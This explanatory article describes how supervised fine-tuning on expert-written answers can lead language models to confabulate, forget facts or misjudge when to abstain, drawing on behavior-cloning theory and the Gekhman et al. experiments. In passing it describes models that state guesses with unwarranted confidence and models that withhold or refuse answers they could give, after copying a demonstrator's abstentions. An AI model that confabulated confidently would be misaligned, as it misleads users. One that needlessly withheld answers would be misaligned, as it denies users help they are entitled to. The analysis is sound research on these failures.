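# Failure modes of imitating expert-written demonstrations in language model fine-tuning

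## What is a model asked to do when it is trained on expert-written answers?

A large language model takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Developers first train the model on a very large collection of text, much of it from the web. This produces a base model, which continues text but doesn't always answer questions. Given the question "What is the capital of Australia?", a base model may produce the answer, or it may produce another quiz question, because the web contains many lists of quiz questions.

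The usual remedy is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). People write good answers to many prompts, and developers train the base model further on these prompt-answer pairs, called demonstrations, until it tends to answer in the same way. SFT is a form of behavior cloning, an older method in which a learner acquires a skill by making an expert's recorded actions as probable as possible in the situations where the expert took them. For a language model, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token.

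SFT makes models more useful. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied it to OpenAI's base model GPT-3 as a step towards the assistant InstructGPT. Human raters preferred the fine-tuned model's outputs to GPT-3's, even when GPT-3 had a carefully written prompt. Critics say SFT also leaves models inventing facts, losing facts they had and sounding more certain than they should. How far those complaints hold depends a good deal on what the training objective includes and omits.

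### The loss, and one step of training

Write $x$ for the prompt, $y = (y_1, \ldots, y_T)$ for the tokens of the expert's answer and $\theta$ for the model's weights. In the form that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives, the loss for one demonstration is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P_\theta(y_t \mid x,\, y_{<t})$$

At each position in the answer, the model receives the prompt and the expert's answer up to that point, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigns to the expert's next token. The loss is zero when that probability is 1 and grows as the probability approaches 0. This is the cross-entropy loss used in pre-training, except that it is computed only on answer tokens. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) writes the loss as a sum over whole answers, $-\sum_i \log p_\theta(y_i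 \mid x_i)$, which differs only in the averaging, since the log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens.

Training lowers the loss by small steps along its gradient. Inside the model every candidate token $j$ has a score $z_j$, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities $p_j$ that add up to 1. If the expert's token is $k$, the gradient of the loss with respect to the scores is simple:

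$$\frac{\partial(-\log p_k)}{\partial z_j} = \begin{cases} p_j - 1 & \text{if } j = k\\ p_j & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A step therefore raises the score of the expert's token in proportion to $1 - p_k$ and lowers every other token's score in proportion to that token's current probability. In the example below, the prompt is the question about Australia and the demonstration is the single word "Canberra". The starting probabilities are invented, and the step has size 1 and acts directly on the scores.

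| First token | Where it leads | Before | Change in score | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | the expert's answer | 0.40 | +0.60 | 0.59 |
| The | "The capital is Canberra" | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.16 |
| Sydney | a wrong answer | 0.15 | −0.15 | 0.10 |
| What | another quiz question | 0.10 | −0.10 | 0.07 |
| I | "I don't know" | 0.02 | −0.02 | 0.016 |
| all others | | 0.08 | close to 0 each | 0.06 |

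The loss on this token falls from 0.92 to 0.53. But the largest drop in probability is in the second row, for "The", which falls more than "Sydney" even though it could have opened a correct sentence. The loss depends only on the probability of the expert's exact tokens, so a correct answer in other words counts as a miss. Much of this effect averages out over many demonstrations with varied phrasing, but there is still a gap in practice between matching the text and answering well. Ouyang and colleagues' SFT models began to overfit after a single pass through the demonstrations, meaning that their loss on held-out demonstrations got worse. Ouyang and colleagues still trained them for 16 passes because human ratings of the answers kept improving.

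The probability of "Sydney" falls in the table only because it competes with "Canberra", and nothing marks it as false. Unlike preference data, a demonstration has no place for a bad answer. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) compares SFT with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of chosen and rejected answers. Its SFT data consist of the same prompts and chosen answers, with the rejected answers left out.

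Training a model on worse answers alongside good ones, so that it can compare them, can matter a lot. In *Olmo 3*, the report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) took a 7-billion-parameter model that had already been through SFT and gave it more SFT on answers from a stronger model, Qwen3 32B. Its average over ten benchmarks fell from 70.3 to 64.5. When they instead used DPO to make the model favor the stronger model's answers over those of a very weak one, the average rose to 72.9. The benchmarks lean towards mathematics, code and reasoning, and a model wrote the answers, so the result is not direct evidence about invented facts. But it does show that answers can be useful as the preferred side of a comparison even when imitating them makes a model worse.

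Third, the loss has the same target regardless of what the model has learned. Suppose the question asks when a village chapel opened. The expert has looked it up and writes "1887", but the fact never appeared in the base model's training data. The model gives "1887" a probability of 0.01 and "I", the start of "I don't know", a probability of 0.30. The training step raises the score of "1887" by 0.99, a larger increase than "Canberra" received, and lowers the score of "I" by 0.30. What the model has learned affects the size of these changes but never their direction. The step would have favored "I don't know" if the expert had written it, but experts write answers based on their own knowledge, not the model's. Whether thousands of such steps add up to a general habit of guessing needs a separate argument.

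That argument depends on how a lesson about one prompt spreads to others. A real training step changes the weights, which all prompts share, and only through them the scores. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) sets out a formula from Ren and Sutherland for the effect of training on $(x, y)$ on the model's predictions for some other prompt $x'$. For small steps of size $\eta$,

$$\Delta \log \pi(\cdot \mid x') \approx -\eta\, \mathcal{A}(x')\, \mathcal{K}(x', x)\, \mathcal{G}(x, y)$$

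Here $\mathcal{G}$ is the gradient on the scores, as in the example above. $\mathcal{K}$ measures how much a weight change that moves the scores for $x$ also moves those for $x'$, and $\mathcal{A}$ converts changes in scores into changes in log-probabilities. If $\mathcal{K}$ is close to zero, training on the chapel question has little effect on other questions. If it is large for every question about an obscure date, training on the chapel question affects all of them. The SFT loss does not determine which happens, so experiments are needed to find out. The formula applies directly only to the first token of an answer, since the input for every later token includes part of the answer.

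### Who writes the answers

"Expert" here means whoever supplies the behavior to copy, whether or not they have specialist knowledge. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, and the demonstration set contained roughly 13,000 training prompts. The contractors wrote most of the prompts as well as the answers. A screening test checked how well candidates recognized sensitive content, how often they agreed with the researchers' rankings and how they handled delicate requests, but it didn't test their knowledge of subjects such as history or medicine. The researchers also told the contractors to prioritize helpfulness to the user over truthfulness while producing training data, then reversed that priority for the final evaluations. Even so, a person with time and a search engine can answer many questions that a base model cannot, and the chapel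 example depends only on that gap.

Few developers now rely on contractors alone. *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) describes SFT data that combine human-written demonstrations with synthetic data. *Grove MoE* (2025) starts from one to two million examples of human annotation and open-source material, then adds answers from several language models, citing the scarcity and cost of human data. In the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), the custom part of the data mix combines human-written prompts with instructions from stronger "teacher" models. *Motif 3* (2026) uses mainly existing public datasets, supplemented with collected and synthetic text. Ettinger and colleagues used over two million prompts for the SFT stage of Olmo 3 Instruct. Where a dataset came with answers from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, they replaced those answers with new ones from GPT-4.1.

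Cost explains much of this. Banerjee and colleagues put the cost of a preference example at about $1.30 when annotated by humans and about one cent when synthetic, for the same kind of helpfulness task. Writing an answer from scratch presumably costs more than choosing between two.

The loss is the same whoever wrote the target answer. However, an experiment on "SFT" from 2025 or 2026 may well use no human-written answers, in which case its result applies to answers written by human experts only if the mechanism behind it does not depend on who wrote them.

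### Where SFT sits in the sequence

Pre-training fits a model to trillions of tokens of general text to produce the base model. SFT then trains that model on demonstrations. Preference training uses judgments of which of two answers is better. RLHF fits a reward model to these judgments and then runs reinforcement learning against its scores, while methods such as DPO train on the judgments directly. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards as replacing the learned reward model with a rule-based checker, so a solution to a mathematics problem earns a reward only if it passes the check.

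This order is usual but not required. Ettinger and colleagues also ran reinforcement learning directly on the base model, without SFT, and Apple's developers used a reward model and rule-based checks within one reinforcement learning stage. Base training almost always takes most of the time. It took about 47 of the roughly 56 days that Ettinger and colleagues needed for their 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. SFT is therefore a short, late stage, applied to a model that has already learned most of the facts it will ever learn. Below, known facts are those the base model can reliably produce when asked, and unknown facts are those it cannot, even if people know them.

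### Three errors under one name

Researchers use "hallucination" for any false or unsupported output, and the word covers at least three errors that call for different tests.

A confabulation is a specific claim that a model states as fact without an adequate basis. For example, a model with no information about where a minor botanist was born might still name a town when asked. The answer is a confabulation even if the guess is right, so a count of wrong answers understates how often confabulation happens. To study it, an experimenter first has to establish what information the base model lacks.

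Factual forgetting occurs when a model answers a question correctly before fine-tuning but incorrectly afterward. For example, asked for the capital of Australia, the base model says "Canberra" and the fine-tuned model says "Sydney". Detecting this requires asking the same question before and after fine-tuning, because a single score for the fine-tuned model cannot show what was lost. Models can also lose skills. Banerjee and colleagues trained the base model Qwen-2.5-7B on human-annotated summaries of Reddit posts and had another model compare its summaries with reference summaries. It won 41% of the comparisons before training but only 20% after training on 230 examples, and it needed about 6,000 examples to return to its original win rate. The researchers think a small training set may damage an ability before there is enough data to improve it. However, they ran SFT and then DPO in each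 case, so the drop may not be due to SFT alone.

A faithfulness error is a claim that is absent from, or contradicts, a text supplied in the prompt. For example, a summary might put the next meeting on Thursday when the minutes put it on Tuesday. A true claim can also be a faithfulness error, as when the summary gives the chairman's correct age but the minutes never mention it. The hallucination rates most often quoted for InstructGPT, 21% compared with 41% for GPT-3, measure these errors on tasks where Ouyang and colleagues required the output to use only information from the input. The rates provide little evidence about what either model does when asked about the botanist.

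Many apparent conflicts in the literature arise because "hallucination" can refer to either faithfulness errors or confabulation. Training a model to stick to a supplied document can reduce faithfulness errors without changing how often it confabulates, so two papers can correctly report opposite effects on "hallucination".

### Confidence, silence and the source of the text

A model that lacks a fact can still behave well, by signaling doubt or by declining to answer. Calibration is agreement between how confident a model is and how often it is right. If $c$ is its stated confidence, perfect calibration means

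$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = c) = c$$

for every value of $c$, so that of all the answers it gives at 70% confidence, 70% are correct. Researchers read the confidence either from the model's token probabilities or from its wording ("I'm fairly sure"), and the two can disagree. Calibration is also not accuracy. A model that is right half the time and always reports 50% is perfectly calibrated and not much use. The survey *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025) lists erratic certainty estimates among the complications that accompany new knowledge in SFT.

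Demonstrations can include abstention, which means declining to answer or saying "I don't know". *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* describes how Apple's developers wrote prompts asking for information that was not in an image and paired them with refusals. A model that abstains on every question makes no factual errors, so an error rate means little without the share of questions the model attempted.

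The last distinction concerns where the training text comes from. In reinforcement learning, a policy is the rule a learner uses to pick its actions, and for a language model that is its distribution over next tokens. On-policy data are text sampled from the model being trained. Off-policy data are text from any other source, whether a person or another model. A contractor's answer is off-policy, and so is an answer from GPT-4.1 used to train Olmo. The survey *Deep Research* (2025) describes two ways of making SFT data with models: distillation from a stronger model, which is off-policy, and repeated fine-tuning of a model on its own output, which is on-policy.

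SFT can therefore be close to on-policy. In *ActICL* (2026), a method for training models that work with images and tools, each model generates its own attempts at a set of tasks. The developers keep 4,000 attempts that earn full marks, at most two per query, and run ordinary SFT on them. The stated reason is to keep the training targets within what the model can already do, whereas a human expert's answer may be beyond the model's ability.

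## Why would imitating someone who knows more teach a model to make things up?

Experts mostly write about things they know or can look up, so their demonstrations contain many confident answers and few admissions of ignorance. A model trained on them gets little practice saying "I don't know", however little it knows. OpenAI (2022) listed this among ChatGPT's limitations at launch, explaining that supervised training misleads the model because demonstrators write from their own knowledge, while the ideal answer depends on what the model knows.

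AI researcher Leo Gao had worked through the reasoning a year earlier in *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated* (2021). His main example is about asking questions. Suppose a human demonstrator has more common sense than the model. The human rarely needs to ask about everyday matters, so the demonstrations contain few such questions. The model needs to ask more often, but it copies the human's rate. Where the human acted on something they knew, the model has to guess, and acts as confidently as the human did.

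### What the best possible imitator does

Let $h$ be a fact that the expert knows and the model doesn't, and let $P(x \mid h)$ be the probability that the expert writes answer $x$ when the fact is $h$. The prompt is the same throughout, so it can stay out of the notation. Averaged over many demonstrations that look alike to the model, the SFT loss is

$$-\sum_h P(h) \sum_x P(x \mid h)\, \log p_\theta(x) \;=\; -\sum_x P(x)\, \log p_\theta(x), \qquad P(x) = \sum_h P(x \mid h)\,P(h)$$

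The model cannot see $h$, so its probabilities $p_\theta(x)$ have to be the same whatever $h$ is. The loss is then lowest when $p_\theta(x) = P(x)$, the average of what the expert would write under each version of the fact, weighted by how likely that version is. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (Weihs, Jain and colleagues, 2020) proves the same result, which it calls policy averaging, for agents that learn from a better-informed teacher. The result holds whenever the student can represent any behavior based on what it can see.

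We can also produce answers with exactly this distribution by drawing a value of $h$ at random from $P(h)$, then writing what an expert who had observed that value would write. Gao makes this point in a footnote, and it is the core of the argument. A perfect imitator need not carry out these two steps internally, but its answers are indistinguishable from those of someone who picks a fact at random and reports it as something they looked up.

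In the derivation, $P(h)$ is how often each fact occurs among demonstrations that look the same to the model. But no real dataset asks about the same chapel a thousand times and gets different dates. A real model has to extrapolate from other chapels and from its pre-training, so $P(h)$ becomes the model's own credence, meaning the probability it assigns to each fact. That step is an assumption about how a well-trained network generalizes, and the theorem doesn't cover it.

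### An example with four candidate answers

In the village chapel example, the model has narrowed the opening date to four candidate years. We assume its credences are accurate across many such questions, so a candidate with a credence of 0.4 is right 40% of the time. The expert has looked up the date and always answers.

| Answer | Model's credence | Chance that the imitator gives it | Chance that it gives it and is right |
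|---|---|---|---|
| 1887 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| 1878 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| 1891 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| 1902 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| "I don't know" | | 0 | |
| Total | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.30 |

The imitator is right 30% of the time if it samples its answers and 40% of the time if it always gives its top answer. It never abstains in either case, because its probability of abstaining is the expert's averaged over $h$, and the expert never abstained for any value of $h$.

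Whether this is a problem depends on how bad a wrong answer is. In a pub quiz, where wrong answers lose no points, guessing is the right policy. But if a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses a point and "I don't know" scores nothing, then sampling an answer averages −0.4 points and giving the top answer averages −0.2, so the model would do better to abstain. The training loss doesn't include these scores, so the imitator guesses in both cases.

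The imitator's token probabilities are still calibrated in this example, so a researcher who checked only those would find nothing wrong. But the wording is miscalibrated, because "The chapel opened in 1887" expresses no doubt, just as the expert had none.

Expert demonstrators do sometimes admit ignorance, but this prevents only some of the guessing. Suppose that out of 100 questions, the model can't answer 40 and the expert can't answer 10. A model that imitates the expert perfectly abstains as often as the expert does, about 10 times. Even if all 10 are questions the model can't answer either, which is plausible since the same obscure facts tend to be hard for both, it still guesses on the other 30.

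Sometimes a better-informed teacher never demonstrates the right action for the student. Weihs and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which the player chooses a door. Opening one door earns 1 point but requires a code, which the student can learn only by trial and error. The other doors need no code. One of them, different in each round, earns 2 points, and the rest lose 2. The teacher knows which door earns 2 and always opens it. A student that imitates the teacher opens the doors without codes at random and, with four doors in all, loses two-thirds of a point per round on average. It could have earned 1 point per round by learning the code, but the teacher never demonstrates opening that door. Similarly, an expert who knows the answer never shows a language model when to say "I don't know" or "let me check". *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) describes the same problem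 for exploration, which the imitator never sees because an informed expert has no reason to look for information.

In a separate grid-world experiment, Weihs and colleagues found that students learned the best policies from teachers whose view of the grid was closest to their own. At least in a small artificial environment, then, a teacher who sees more can be worse to learn from.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, had considered the same gap and did not think it was serious. In Arbital's *Against mimicry*, he writes that the human's extra inputs "will be naturally absorbed into the prediction problem". This correctly describes $P(x)$, but absorbing the missing input is what makes the model guess. His own objection to imitation was that the imitator may lack the human's abilities. Suppose a human stacks some blocks in three seconds and drops them 5% of the time. A robot that can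 stack only slowly, but can drop blocks just as a human does, may match the human best by dropping them every time. Stacking them slowly would be better, but the human never demonstrates it.

### Why the failure is silent

Gao considers fixing this by putting everything the expert knows into the prompt. He thinks this is impractical because people leave so much of what they know unstated. He also thinks it is dangerous to rely on, because if the developers forget something, the model guesses without giving any sign that anything is missing.

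In the derivation, the imitator's answers have the same overall distribution as the expert's, so a reader who doesn't know when the chapel opened cannot tell from the style of an answer whether the date was looked up or guessed. Repeating the question would help, though most users ask only once. The expert would give the same date each time, whereas two independent samples from the imitator in the example agree only 30% of the time.

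### What happens after the first guess

When an answer is longer than a single date, the model's guess becomes part of the text from which it predicts the next token. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) showed why this causes further errors in *Shaking the foundations*, a DeepMind report.

In a simple example, one of two boxes holds a prize and the other holds a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box, so someone who sees the expert open box 1 can correctly conclude that the prize is there. A model trained on records of the expert's choices has to choose without knowing where the prize is, so it picks each box with probability one half. If it picks box 1 and treats that choice as evidence, as it would the expert's, it becomes certain that the prize is in box 1, although the chance is still one half.

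The model's mistake is to treat its own choice as evidence of where the prize is. Let $\theta$ be the location of the prize and $a$ the box opened. For an expert's choice, the right calculation is $P(\theta \mid a)$, because experts pick the box with the prize. For the model's own choice, it is $P(\theta \mid \mathrm{do}(a))$, where "do" marks an action whose cause was unrelated to $\theta$. In this game $P(\theta \mid \mathrm{do}(a)) = P(\theta)$, because opening a box at random gives the model no information about the prize's location until it looks inside. A language model's own tokens enter the context in the same form as anyone else's, with no such marker to distinguish them.

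Ortega and colleagues also simulated a game with five slot machines, in which the model imitates an expert who usually picks the best one. They show three 20-round runs for each of two methods. When the model treated its past choices as evidence, it settled on a wrong machine in two of the three runs. When it treated them as its own interventions, it ended up mostly choosing the best machine in all three. Three runs are only an illustration, but the behavior matches the theory's prediction.

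In text, once the model has written that the chapel opened in 1887, the year of Queen Victoria's Golden Jubilee, it becomes likely to add that the villagers built it to mark the occasion. An expert who wrote "1887" would have had grounds for it, so in the training data a date is good evidence for the details that follow. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski et al., 2024) gives a similar example. A model that is unsure who wrote a paper guesses "Maxwell", then treats its own guess as evidence and becomes more confident in it in later tokens.

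Ortega and colleagues and Douglas and colleagues both say that more data of the same kind or a larger network won't remove this bias, because the model is already predicting its training data correctly. A larger model with broader pre-training will know more facts, though, so fewer will be hidden from it. Ortega and colleagues also accept that the effect is small when the context contains a lot of information about the hidden fact. The effect should therefore be weaker on well-documented subjects than on obscure ones.

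### From a perfect imitator to ordinary fine-tuning

Gao and Ortega describe what a model would do if it matched its demonstrations perfectly. In a public lecture at Berkeley in April 2023, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman described what fine-tuning might do to an actual network. According to The Decoder, he compared a pre-trained model's knowledge to a graph of facts and said that fine-tuning teaches the model a function that operates on this graph to produce answers.

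Suppose the fine-tuning data contain the question "What is the genre of Star Wars?" with the answer "Sci-Fi". If that fact is already in the graph, the model learns to look up the answer and output it. Now suppose the data also contain a question about the name of the Han Solo spin-off film, with the answer "Solo", but the film is missing from the graph. The answer is true, but the model has nothing to look up, so on Schulman's account it learns to answer anyway. He added that the people who write demonstrations usually can't tell which case applies, since they don't know what the network contains.

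Yoav Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, spelled out the argument a few days later and clarified its conditions. It applies only to questions the model must answer from its own knowledge, not to tasks like summarizing a supplied text or writing a story. Goldberg sees two possible outcomes when the model is trained on an answer it doesn't know. It may memorize that one question and answer, which is harmless but achieves little, because the training is meant to affect questions outside the training set. Or it may generalize, and learn to produce something that looks like an answer.

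Goldberg and Schulman both extended the argument to demonstrations written by models. Developers had begun training small open models, most famously Stanford's Alpaca, on the output of OpenAI's systems. Schulman predicted that a smaller network trained this way would hallucinate more. Goldberg expected the smaller model to make things up where the larger one had stated facts it knew, and thought it might also refuse questions it could have answered because the larger model had refused them. These errors can arise whenever the writer and the learner know different things, whether the writer is a person or a model.

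In the ideal-imitator argument, the model makes things up because the demonstrations lack abstentions where it would need them. Schulman instead blames the individual demonstrations whose answers the model doesn't know. On his account, developers would remove the source of the harm if they removed those demonstrations and kept the rest. Even then, nothing in the loss would make the model abstain when a user later asks about something it doesn't know.

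### When the model knows more than the expert

The model can also have knowledge that the expert lacks. The expert's answers can't depend on that knowledge, so a perfect imitator's answers can't either. A contractor who writes "I don't know" in response to a question about an obscure enzyme teaches the model to withhold an answer it may have. Gao describes an agent that gathers information it doesn't need and then discards it, so its decision is as bad as the human's. He considers this less dangerous than the overconfident case, though it wastes effort and could lead developers to underestimate what the model can do.

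Both errors can occur in the same model, because an expert may know more than the model about plumbing and less about enzymes. They can also occur when the expert and the model have the same information. In another of Gao's examples, a human and a model can each do a sum mentally or take a small penalty to use a calculator. If the model copies how often the human uses the calculator, it will use it too rarely if it is worse than the human at mental arithmetic, and too often if it is better.

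A model can, however, learn things that the people it imitates don't know. *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (2023) describes a hypothetical language model trained to predict records of astronomical observations. It might pick up a cycle that no human had noticed and so forecast future observations better than the people who made the records. This works because the observations follow the cycle, whereas an expert's "I don't know" contains no such trace of the right answer.

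### Objections

One objection in the replies to Goldberg's post is that the model just learns the new fact. Schulman's account seems to assume that the graph of facts stays fixed while fine-tuning adjusts something on top of it. But developers often update all the weights, and training on the "Solo" question makes "Solo" more likely the next time someone asks. On this view, fine-tuning is more pre-training, and nobody thinks that training on a new fact during pre-training teaches a model to lie.

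The first half of this is right, and Goldberg had allowed for it with the case of memorization. But the concern was about other questions. Storing "Solo" fixes only one question, which the developers could already answer, and the same update can also make the model more likely to answer other questions when it doesn't know the answer.

A stronger objection is that the harm depends on whether guessing spreads beyond the trained questions, which is determined by the size of $\mathcal{K}$ in the Ren and Sutherland formula. The model could learn to use its knowledge where it has some and memorize the rest as exceptions. Most demonstrations might involve facts the model knows, in which case they would mostly teach it to use its knowledge.

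There is still some reason to expect the habit of answering instead of abstaining to spread to other questions. The training step on the chapel question raised the score of "1887" and lowered the score of the token that begins "I don't know". Over a thousand obscure questions, training raises the scores of many different answers but lowers the score of that same token each time. The decrease is also larger for unknown facts if the base model was more likely to abstain on them. The unknown examples therefore all discourage abstention. This makes the habit plausible, but it doesn't show how far it would spread, or whether it would affect only questions that the model can't answer.

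Goldberg claims that his argument "provably holds", but that is true only of the part about the perfect imitator. The part about generalization is conditional, as his own wording shows, and neither he nor Schulman offered an experiment to establish the condition. One commenter correctly noted that the case rested on reasoning alone, and pointed out that in OpenAI's InstructGPT results, the SFT models hallucinated less than the base models. That result doesn't refute Goldberg's argument, because it concerns faithfulness errors, which his argument leaves out.

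The objection that most changes this argument is that pre-training may teach a model to make things up in the same way as SFT, since people who write web pages also know things the model doesn't. *Don’t hallucinations show that modern AIs are weak?*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, gives the example of a legal brief. Where the real brief cites a case, an invented citation resembles the real text far more than "I don't know the precedent" does, so a text predictor is more likely to produce the invention. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues more generally that the objectives used in training would produce errors even if the training text contained none. *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations* argues that, contrary to the usual account, models come out of pre-training guessing all the time and later training reduces the guessing.

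The derivation supports this objection, since every line still holds if the contractor is replaced with the author of a web page. Gao would probably not dispute it, because he describes prompting GPT-3, a base model, as behavior cloning on a larger scale, and his argument doesn't single out SFT. Schulman and Goldberg do single it out, so they need the additional claim that SFT makes a model more prone to guess than it was after pre-training.

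One possible reason is that pretraining and SFT imitate different people. The web contains experts, forum users who write "no idea, sorry", and encyclopedia editors who note that a date is uncertain. A base model learns from all of them, so it gives some probability to expressing doubt. If the demonstrations all come from someone who answers, SFT shifts that probability towards confident answers. The size of this effect depends on how often the base model would have expressed doubt. If it almost never did, SFT can't reduce this much further, and the fair criticism is that it misses a chance to teach abstention.

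### What an experiment could refute

If the knowledge gap is the cause, a true demonstration should do harm only when the model doesn't already know the fact it states. To test this, a researcher can sort demonstrations into facts the model knows and facts it doesn't, keep the number, length and style of the answers equal, and fine-tune a copy of the model on each set. When tested on questions that appeared in neither set, the copy trained on unknown facts should confabulate more. If both copies do equally badly, the cause is not the knowledge gap and is more likely something that all the demonstrations share, such as their format.

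A second test changes only the targets, replacing the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know". Abstention should then rise on new questions the model can't answer and stay much lower on those it can. This requires the model to have some internal sign of what it knows. The Decoder reports that Schulman believed models have one, at least for simple questions. Without it, abstention would rise equally on both kinds of question, and even carefully written demonstrations could not teach the distinction.

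Repeated sampling can help separate a guess from a false belief. If a model's confidence is spread over several answers, its responses should vary when a researcher asks the same question many times, as the four dates do. A model that gives the same wrong date every time behaves as though it had stored that date, but a model nearly certain of a wrong guess would behave the same way.

The hidden-variable argument doesn't imply that a model will lose facts it had. If the model was sure before training that the capital of Australia is Canberra, the perfect imitator still answers Canberra. On questions the model can't answer, its accuracy even rises, from zero if it used to abstain to 30% or 40% in the chapel example. An experiment that counts only right answers could therefore record an improvement while confabulation got worse. If accuracy falls on questions the base model got right, perfect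 imitation can't explain the drop. Either the habit of guessing has spread to questions where the model had the answer, or the training has damaged the stored facts.

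## Does training on facts the model does not know make it less accurate?

Training on facts the model does not know makes it less accurate at short factual question answering, mostly once it has trained long enough to memorize those facts. Most later work builds on the experiment in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* by Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024). They fine-tuned copies of one base model on equally large sets of true question-answer pairs and varied how many of the answers the model already knew.

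### Sorting facts by what the model knows

The base model was Google's PaLM 2-S. The questions came from EntityQuestions, a dataset of question-answer pairs built from facts in the database Wikidata, such as "Where is Paris located?" and "France". The questions come without documents, so the model has to answer from facts stored in its weights. Each training set held 6,142 pairs covering 12 kinds of fact, such as birthplaces, spouses and record labels. No person or place in the test set appeared in the training set, so a model could answer a test question only if it had learned the fact in pre-training.

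Gekhman and colleagues devised a procedure called SLiCK (Sampling-based Categorization of Knowledge) to grade each fact. They asked the base model each question in ten different prompts, each starting with four solved examples of the same kind. For each prompt, they took one answer by greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token at every step, and 16 more by random sampling. The grade depends on how many of these 170 answers match the reference.

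| Grade | Greedy answers | Sampled answers | Share of the data | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | all correct | any result | 24% | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) |
| MaybeKnown | some correct | any result | 23% | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) |
| WeaklyKnown | none correct | at least one correct | 17% | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist) |
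| Unknown | none correct | none correct | 36% | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) |

The Unknown grade seems sound, since no fine-tuned model got more than 3.2% of the Unknown test questions right. The other three grades all count as "known" in the main experiment, which is a loose standard because one lucky sample in 160 is enough to make a fact WeaklyKnown.

### The harm comes with memorization

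Gekhman and colleagues trained each copy for 50 passes over its data, by which point it had memorized every pair. The copies learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Accuracy on held-out questions peaked after 5 to 10 passes, when a copy had learned most of the known pairs and only a few of the unknown ones. Accuracy then fell as the copy learned the rest.

A linear regression on measurements taken after every pass describes the relationship:

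$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|}$$

Here $|D|$ is the size of the training set, and $N_{\text{known}}$ and $N_{\text{unknown}}$ are the numbers of known and unknown training pairs that the model has learned so far. Learning a known pair raises test accuracy, and learning an unknown pair lowers it by about as much. The equation accounts for 86% of the variance in accuracy.

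For a training set in which half the facts are unknown, the equation predicts that learning all the unknown facts lowers accuracy by $8.3 \times 0.5$, or about 4.2 percentage points. With such a set, measured accuracy fell by 4.2 points, from 43.0% at its peak to 38.8% after 50 passes. The equation fits less well when all the facts are unknown. Accuracy then fell by 11.7 points, from 37.5% to 25.8%, but the equation predicts a drop of at most 8.3 points.

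The number of unknown facts learned rises with the amount of training, so the regression alone can't separate their effects on accuracy. Gekhman and colleagues also ran a comparison that can, removing the unknown pairs from each training set and training on the rest. Fifty passes over the remaining data did almost no harm, so long training is damaging mainly when there are unknown facts to memorize. When training stopped at the early peak in accuracy, removing the unknown pairs made almost no difference. Developers can therefore avoid most of the loss either by stopping early or by filtering out the unknown facts.

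Accuracy also fell by up to 6 points on seven kinds of fact that were absent from the training data, compared with up to 14 points on the kinds that were present. Training a model on "Where is X located?" questions whose answers it does not know can therefore make it worse at answering "Who founded Y?"

Gekhman and colleagues measure factual forgetting, though they call these errors hallucinations. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), which rebuilds their setup, describes the effect as factual forgetting. The main experiment provides little evidence about confabulation because every training pair had a real answer, so the models answered every question, and they got nearly all the Unknown test questions wrong however they had been trained.

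### Partly known facts are the most useful

Gekhman and colleagues also trained separate copies of the model, each on a single grade. The table gives test accuracy in percent at the early peak and after 50 passes, both for all test questions and for only the HighlyKnown ones. The overall figures look low partly because a third of the test questions are Unknown.

| Training facts | All questions, early peak | All questions, 50 passes | HighlyKnown questions, early peak | HighlyKnown questions, 50 passes |
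|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.7 | 98.4 |
| MaybeKnown | 43.6 | 43.2 | 98.4 | 97.5 |
| WeaklyKnown | 39.2 | 35.4 | 95.0 | 73.5 |
| Unknown | 37.5 | 25.8 | 95.6 | 55.8 |
| Natural mixture | 43.5 | 41.8 | 98.0 | 95.5 |

The fourth row shows the forgetting most clearly. The base model had answered the HighlyKnown questions correctly in all ten prompts, but after 50 passes over unknown facts, the fine-tuned model missed 44% of these questions. A model fine-tuned on the natural mixture, about a third of which is Unknown, missed fewer than 5%. A dataset that resembles the natural mixture is therefore much less harmful than one made up of unknown facts.

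Training on MaybeKnown facts worked better than training on HighlyKnown facts, which are the best known. It raised accuracy on MaybeKnown test questions to 69.9%, compared with 60.1% after training on HighlyKnown facts, with almost no loss of accuracy on HighlyKnown questions. A plausible reason is that MaybeKnown facts train the model to retrieve facts it recalls unreliably.

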